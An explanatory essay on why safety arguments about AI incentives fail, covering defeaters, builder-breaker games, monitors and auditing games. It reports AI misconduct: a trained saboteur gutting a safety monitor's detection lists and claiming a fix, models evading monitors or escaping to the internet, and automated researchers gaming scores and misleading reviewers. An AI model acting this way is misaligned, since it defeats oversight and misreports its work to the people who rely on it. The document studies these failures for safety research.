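The last column is partly a judgement, since a premise may look strong only because nobody has tested it. Most work on off switches, reward tampering and goal learning uses mathematics or small simulated worlds, so it provides little evidence about whether a large trained model would behave like the agent in the proof. The premises also overlap. In the help desk example, the disguised closure was missing from both the model and the list of bad acts.

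Mathematical mistakes caused few of the failures. The main exception is prover-estimator debate, whose first theorem relied on a faulty definition. The other proofs were mostly correct but covered less than readers might have hoped.

Some arguments don't require a list of every bad act, but they do require some other complete list. An argument from myopic training needs a list of the processes that select among policies, and an argument that a causal path is missing needs a list of causal arrows. These lists may be easier to check than a list of everything a clever agent might do, but one omission can still defeat the argument.

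### How much the system's ability matters

The proofs about compensation for shutdown, missing paths, uninfluenceable learning and scoring rules hold however capable the system is. They describe a best policy, so they apply more closely to a system that is better at finding one. But such a system is also more likely to find an option that the designers left out of their model, such as the lock that read the agent's reward function. Greater ability can therefore make the training premise more likely to hold and the model premise more likely to fail.

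Other arguments depend on how capable the system is compared with its overseer. MONA needs someone who can judge each step, and debate needs a judge who can settle the last disputed point. In the earlier monitoring example, an honest attempt earned 0.3 and cheating earned 1 unless the monitor caught it. If the monitor catches 80% of disguised cheating, that cheating earns 0.2 on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns. If the next model disguises its cheating well enough that the monitor catches only 60%, cheating earns 0.4, and the argument fails even though the objective has not changed.

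Developers who rely on an overseer have to measure her performance again for each new model. They also have to retest monitoring that works only because a model must write out its plan, since a later model may not need to. The original proof about debate has the opposite problem, because real debaters are too weak to find every flaw.

### Valid proofs and true conclusions

A proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusion is true of a real system only if the premises describe that system well enough. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) illustrates this with a physical triangle whose shorter sides measure 3 and 4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the third side is 5.

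Suppose someone needs to be 99% confident that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. They are 99% confident that each shorter side is within 0.02 of its stated length, and 99% confident that the angle between them is within one degree of a right angle. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate that these small uncertainties reduce confidence in the conclusion to 66%, even though the theorem is correct.

A proof that nobody can start an engine without authorisation might contain a bug, rely on an inaccurate model of the engine, or establish a theorem that does not express what people mean by "authorised". All three problems have occurred in arguments about incentives: the debate theorem had a bug, the diagram without the lock was inaccurate, and the shutdown theorem defined manipulation too narrowly.

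Goodenough and Weinstock also suggest checking that trivial facts about the system hold in the model, such as that every state can occur. If the model gave nobody a way to start the engine, the security theorem would hold simply because the engine could never start. Likewise, a no-incentive theorem would be uninformative if it were proved in a grid world where the agent cannot tamper.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set a higher standard than validity. An argument is sound if it is valid and people judge its premises to be true, and indefeasibly sound if no credible new information would change that judgement. They acknowledge that even an indefeasibly sound argument can leave some doubt, because the judgement may depend on a search for hazards that nobody can be sure is complete.

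### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates the risk of a disaster, the result assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the risk that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk that an AI system will sabotage its overseers at 0.1%. There is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The total is

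0.1% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%.

More than four fifths of the total risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Refining the argument until its risk estimate reached zero would lower the total only to 0.5%. Halving the chance that the argument is unsound would lower the total to about 0.35%, so checking the argument is a better use of effort than refining its estimate.

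Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. This was the same kind of model error as a missing arrow, and it happened in a serious experiment whose stakes were known to be high.

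Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examine a safety argument for an earlier collider in New York. That argument put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. It needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the first argument's conclusion may well have been true despite the flaw.

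The probability of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest figure to estimate. It may be high for AI, because a mistake in a no-incentive argument may be a loophole that scores well, and training reinforces whatever scores well. In physics, by contrast, a mistake in the argument does not make the destruction of the Earth any more likely. If the risk given a flaw were 50% instead of 10%, the total risk in the example would be about 2.6%.

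One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that if no plausible mechanism links the pencil to a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. That reply does not help a developer whose system has known ways to do harm.

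The more premises an argument depends on, the more ways it can fail. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. By the same calculation, if the model, training and coverage premises of a no-incentive argument each deserve 90% confidence, and doubts about them are independent, the whole argument deserves only about 73%.

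Confidence scores can make a guess look like a measurement. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate them to make a case look more rigorous than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues use such scores to decide which parts of a case need more work, not whether to accept the case.

### Arguments that share a premise

A second argument for the same conclusion should reduce the chance of error. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) explain that two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%, but they think real arguments are unlikely to be independent.

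Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and both assume that the trained system pursues the objective its designers analysed. If this assumption is false, both arguments fail. If it has an 8% chance of being false, adding the second argument reduces the chance of having no sound argument from 10% to about 8%, not to the 1% expected if the arguments were independent. Adding more arguments with the same assumption could not reduce that chance below 8%.

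A developer who combines compensation for shutdown, a path-specific objective and myopic rewards is in this position, because all three depend on the training premise. Adding a sandbox would be different, because a sandbox is meant to contain the system whatever it has learned to pursue, and so doesn't depend on that premise.

More evidence of the same kind also reduces doubt only up to a point. Bloomfield and Littlewood imagine software that handles 4,603 test cases without failing. This result gives 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, and one cautiously treats the claim as false in that case, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. Running more tests cannot reduce it below 1%. For a model that may recognise tests, the doubt about whether they resemble real use could be much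 larger than 1%.

Even a large community of independent experts can be overconfident. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overstated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

It helps to design each argument for the case in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that did this. It first argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and if such black holes were dangerous, we would already have seen harm from similar ones produced by cosmic rays. If that argument failed too, calculations and observations of old stars implied that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

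A control argument about AI has a similar role because it starts from the assumption that the system wants to cause harm. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that a second argument designed around the first one's known weaknesses could, in theory, add more confidence than an independent one.

### Confidence from removing doubts

Instead of adding reasons to believe a claim, one can remove reasons to doubt it. Francis Bacon proposed this approach to scientific theories in 1620, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, applied it to software. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which might appear at the help desk as follows:

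- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a disguised wrong closure that earns more than an open ticket.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the company may have measured the reviewer's detection rate before the assistant learned to disguise errors.
- An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is correct. For example, the company may have infer­red that no profitable cheat exists because none on its list is profitable.

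Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons for doubt) removed out of the number found. Their example is a medical device whose keypad markings should be unambiguous. They identify six defeaters and remove four, so their confidence is "four out of six". They stress that this is neither a fraction nor a probability, and that the two remaining doubts matter more than the total.

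The method requires people to say which doubt each piece of evidence removes. Until they do, a clean test record adds no confidence. If the doubt is that the assistant has learned to cheat only when nobody is checking, a clean record from supervised tests may not remove it.

A defeater can also show that the original claim was too weak. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an electrician who argues that a new light works because its bulb, switch and wiring are all sound. Someone objects that these parts may soon fail. After investigating, the electrician adds a claim about how long the light will last. The shutdown theorem needed a similar correction, because an agent with no reason to resist shutdown today may still let the shutdown switch break.

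The count can mislead if people treat it as a score. Suppose one team lists three doubts and removes all three, while another lists 30 and removes 28. The first team gets a perfect score, but the second has probably examined its system more thoroughly. A team could also raise its score by adding and answering trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt.

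Unlisted defeaters are a deeper problem. Goodenough and colleagues include "not all design errors have been identified" among the defeaters for the keypad. The same entry belongs on every list of bad incentives, but no one can remove it without knowing what is missing. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts and that someone eventually has to decide that enough have been resolved. Their method makes that decision visible so others can challenge it.

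The list also depends on what counts as harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide. A company that lists only catastrophes may leave out flattery, even if a model that learns to flatter its users could later flatter its overseers too.

### Foreseeing failures or waiting for a demonstration

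Many of the flaws in these arguments come from thought experiments. For example, nobody has seen an AI system build an arm to press its own off switch. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take such possibilities before someone demonstrates them.

One side, associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that people must foresee the failures of very capable systems by reasoning. *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an unfinished article on the AI alignment site Arbital, makes the case. An AI system might behave well until it becomes capable enough for a different strategy to work better. Before then, it may have no bad intention, so even reading its thoughts perfectly would not reveal the problem. If one predicted failure of this kind is real and catastrophic, a developer who relies only on observation will learn about it too late.

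The other side holds that a claimed flaw deserves belief only once someone has demonstrated it. Many computer security researchers similarly ask anyone who reports a vulnerability to show a working attack. People can imagine far more flaws than exist, and they tend to remember the warnings that came true. Flaws that appear in toy examples may also vanish in realistic systems. A commenter on Arbital's article makes a related complaint, that nobody has modelled some of the predicted problems explicitly enough to say when they would cause a catastrophe.

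Supporters of this view also expect milder versions of dangerous failures to appear first, giving people time to understand and fix the cause. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports this expectation, because it was serious but survivable and led OpenAI to require safety cases. But another OpenAI model reached the live internet in September, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers pushed it to. Early failures help only if people notice them and fix the cause, not just the most recent example.

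The two sides would accept different evidence against their views. To change their mind, someone who relies on foresight would need a good reason to think that every dangerous failure will first appear in a weaker system, in a form that people can notice and survive. An explanation of why a particular predicted failure won't occur would be enough to change their mind about that failure. Good behaviour by today's systems would be weak evidence against the theory, which predicts it. This makes the theory hard to test, although researchers can test some of its mechanisms. For example, Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can teach myopic agents to act for later reward.

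Someone who waits for demonstrations of flaws should change their mind if a capable system fails badly without any milder warning, but if that failure is catastrophic, the evidence will come too late to use. They could reject a particular claimed flaw sooner if it disappeared as experimenters made the setting more realistic.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. One is that a system will fail in a particular way, and it's reasonable to ask for a demonstration of that. The other is that a safety argument probably has some flaw. Critics can support this claim with how often similar arguments have failed, which is how Ord and colleagues use the record of scientific errors. A developer who claims that a system is almost certainly safe can't answer the second claim by asking the critic to identify the flaw.

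The security norm has exceptions for the same reason. Browser developers often treat a bug that corrupts memory as a vulnerability before anyone has built an attack, because many similar bugs have proved exploitable. Cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best-known demonstration had only factored the number 15. They prepared early because a well-understood algorithm would break common codes on a large enough quantum computer, and replacing those codes would take years.

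Some predictions about AI incentives are better supported than others. The claim that an AI forecaster can be rewarded for a false report has a proof and a simple mechanism, so it deserves attention before such a system causes harm, such as a bank run. A story about how a future system might escape deserves less if it has no model of what the system would gain or how. But even a rough argument can justify delaying an irreversible decision, while going ahead requires a much stronger one. Some people who favour demonstrations reply that companies will deploy powerful systems without meeting that standard, so researchers should work first on flaws they can already show.

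Theoretical analysis and experiments have both revealed important flaws. Soares and colleagues discovered the button-pressing arm by reasoning about a formula, without building an agent. The original theoretical analysis of debate had suggested that honest debaters would win, but Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments by watching people debate.

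## Working practices that make flaws easier to notice

A research group can make it someone's job to search for flaws in its proposals. It can also design proposals so that their flaws show up early, and test its reviewers by planting flaws for them to catch.

### Builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the search for an alignment method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would fail. The builder must then either argue that the situation is implausible or propose a new method.

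*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents several rounds of a game about an AI system that operates the machinery of an imaginary vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The system must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict the video so well. The goal is to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the information the system has.

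The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened and label the answers correctly. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow.

The breaker then supposes that the system and the people describe the world differently. The system might track what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The builder says the reporter should then find the diamond in the system's description and put the answer in people's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. The breaker counters with a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

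| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The easy cases include only the first two rows, so both reporters score perfectly and training doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, the human simulator still scores perfectly because it copies their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 99%. An AI system that chooses its actions based on the human simulator's answers gains by tampering, as it did before the builder's proposal.

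The builder could object that no real network reasons this neatly. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network might, and that a strategy meant to work whatever the network learns has to work in that case too. They would also find it strange if a strategy failed on tidy reasoning but worked on messy reasoning.

In the next round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. That reporter passes training and still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

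The builder can then give people AI assistants to improve their understanding. The breaker replies that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow, so the assistants might never catch up. Each of these rounds replaces a vague worry with a specific reporter that the next proposal has to rule out, though none produces a solution.

### Why one plausible story is enough

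The builder claims that a strategy works whatever the network learns, so the breaker can refute the claim with a single counterexample, even an unlikely one. The counterexample must be clear, which means that the system understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better.

*My research methodology*, a post by Christiano, adds that thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice, so researchers can get through many more ideas. They also have to check their failure stories. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicts the world by simulating physics in full detail. He found this was impossible when he filled in the details, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, but a less extreme version held up. When Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a story is convincing enough to abandon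 an algorithm, Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until something shows otherwise. That standard is low, so a lot depends on the breaker's judgement.

Critics can object that such a standard rejects useful methods. A monitor that catches most cheating would fail it, but a company with no monitor would be better off using one. In the comments on Christiano's post, one commenter pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet newly finished bridges almost always stay up. Another replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI.

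Christiano guessed that worst-case research had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted worst-case research and experiments to proceed at the same time.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by Buck Shlegeris, warns that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. Two of the reasons in *Eliciting latent knowledge* have different implications. One is that a method that works on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, before anyone can replace it, which is a reason not to depend on the method for long. The other is that extreme cases are simpler to think about, which is a reason to study them but not a reason to reject an imperfect safeguard today. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not always set a worst-case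 standard. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a search for ways to estimate a network's output from its internal structure, where the method only has to match random sampling on average across networks.

The case for the builder and breaker method rests on reasoning and on examples like the vault. Showing that it leads to safer systems would require comparing groups that use it with groups that don't.

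### The security mindset

People who work in computer security learn to ask how someone could break a system, rather than how it is supposed to work. This habit is called the security mindset, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that alignment researchers need it too. At the help desk, it would have meant asking, before increasing the number of checks, what else an assistant could do with a wrong closure.

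A commenter on *My research methodology* described the security mindset as stricter than Christiano's standard, which is that the designers cannot think of a plausible way for the scheme to fail. According to the commenter, the security mindset also requires them to write out an argument that the scheme works, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano agreed that this goes further, but expected experiments to replace much of the theoretical work by that point.

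A related rule, often called Schneier's law after the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, is that anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves. A designer's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose half of all new proposals have a fatal flaw and designers would find 30% of the flaws in their own work. If a designer searches and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops only from 50% to 41%. If an independent outsider who would find 80% of such flaws also finds nothing, the chance drops to 12%.

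The designer is bad at finding the flaw because whatever made her overlook it while building is likely to make her overlook it again. She is like the observer who checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90. The argument depends on how often each person finds flaws, and a group that has never measured this has no basis for the 80%.

### Designs that are easier to check

A proposal with fewer parts is easier to check because reviewers have less to examine. Four parts form six pairs that might interact badly, while ten parts form 45. A design with few parts can still be unsafe, and a second safeguard may be worth the extra complexity if it covers a failure that the first would miss.

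The same applies to evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assessment based on a few results is easier to put together than one based on hundreds, because the errors can be related in fewer ways. But someone has to choose those results, and everyone else has to trust that choice.

Designers can also state their premises separately. A reviewer can do little to test the claim that a recommender has no incentive to change users' opinions. It is easier to test the premises that the click model learned only from people the recommender had not yet influenced, and that users' later opinions affect the score in no other way. An engineer can check the first premise against the click model's training data without understanding causal diagrams. If the check fails, everyone knows which premise was wrong. Each premise can also have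 its own list of defeaters.

Outsiders need steps they can check for themselves. For example, anyone with the training code can run the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used to reveal hidden incentives. The vetoes that OpenAI gives its managers are less useful if the managers cannot check the argument themselves.

Designers should also prefer failures that people can see and undo. Science can correct its mistakes by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They argue that alignment cannot rely on this kind of correction, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. If a monitor crashes, stopping the run is safer than letting it continue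 with no problems reported. Saving earlier versions of a model also helps, as it did when Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training.

Finally, developers can keep some detectors out of training, as with the reserved monitors discussed earlier. They also need to hide these detectors from the people or programs improving the system.

Most of this advice rests on reasoning and past failures. The evidence is more direct for held-out tests and for how well reviewers find planted flaws.

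### Planting flaws for auditors to find

An audit may find nothing because the system is sound or because the auditors missed something. In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a known flaw and another team tries to find it, so the organisers can tell whether the auditors missed it. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model and its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) so that other researchers could test their own auditing methods.

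In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two without this training. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from around 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

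He got all five right. He was more than 97% sure about each saboteur and put the chance below 50% for each of the others. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so the program ran but could no longer detect anything, and then said the problem was fixed.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summary and average scores, which combined thousands of transcripts, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10 for misconduct, while the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.03, and the increase of 0.03 looks like noise. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

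The saboteurs were harder to pick out because the two harmless models they were compared with behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. The agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help if it had compared them with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

This result is empirical, but it comes from one auditor and five models, and coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. The test was also fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors and sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that do slightly worse work to be much harder to catch, because each poor answer looks like an ordinary mistake. A model that recognises an audit could also behave well until it is over.

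Real audits have since missed serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents. It has added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution. These tests should help with similar failures, but Anthropic added them only after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

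### Automated researchers

AI systems can also propose and test the fixes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

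The project used several of the practices above. The AI researchers tried to improve their results on three to five tests at once, and their total score was zero if they failed to improve on any one of them. They never saw the questions in these tests. Another test was hidden from them completely, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Before each attempt, the AI researcher had to write a short paper describing its method. It could not change the paper after seeing the result, and a monitor checked that the paper matched the code.

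On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. When the AI researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. These results are direct evidence that held-out tests can expose a fix that works only on the measure it was designed for, but they do not show how much each of the other precautions contributed.

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden test to choose which of the leading methods to put through two further checks. The test was then no longer fully independent for the chosen methods, so they relied on Petri, a program that invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

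For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and do not consider the two results directly comparable.

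A check can also be too weak to catch the flaws it is meant for. The project rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but on the instruction-following test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. Scores on that test fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every one passed. Any single drop might have been chance, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods did harm instruction following, even allowing for the runs sharing the same questions.

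The AI researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the AI researcher had rerun the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 flagged methods became a reported result.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

So far, AI reviewers have helped mainly by reading more than people have time to read. Nobody could have read every transcript in Bowman's audit in two hours, but he used the agent's scores to decide where to start. The code monitor likewise read every method in the August project, which would have taken people far longer.

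But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the 39 cases include only cheating that Claude could recognise in its own work. The reviewer caught several attempts to deceive it, but a trick that seemed legitimate to the researcher might seem legitimate to the reviewer for the same reason. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

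Bowkis and colleagues argue that such problems could make AI research misleading even if no system intends to deceive anyone. Models that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so many papers could conclude that a new model is safe and all be wrong. AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

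Training adds another difficulty because it rewards research that reviewers approve of. Suppose a set of reports contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, leaving 28 errors, of which the reviewers catch about nine. If they assume they still catch 74% of errors, they will think about three remain, when about 19 do. The reports have improved, but the reviewers' confidence has risen too much. Planting new errors after each round of training would reveal the drop in the share of errors they catch, as long as some of the planted errors were subtle.

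Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring it, and their argument applies most to questions with no agreed way of checking the answer. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests partly to avoid this difficulty, so that a fix could be judged by test results. Someone still has to judge whether the tests measure what matters. A test can also easily lose its independence. In the project's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But this time Sonnet was optimising for the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri checks.

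Using reviewers from different developers, or people who have not worked with the system, should reduce the overlap in what reviewers miss, though models trained on similar text may still share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this overlap with another kind of auditing game. One team would tell an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. Recording which errors each method of review missed would show which kinds of errors both people and their AI assistants fail to notice.
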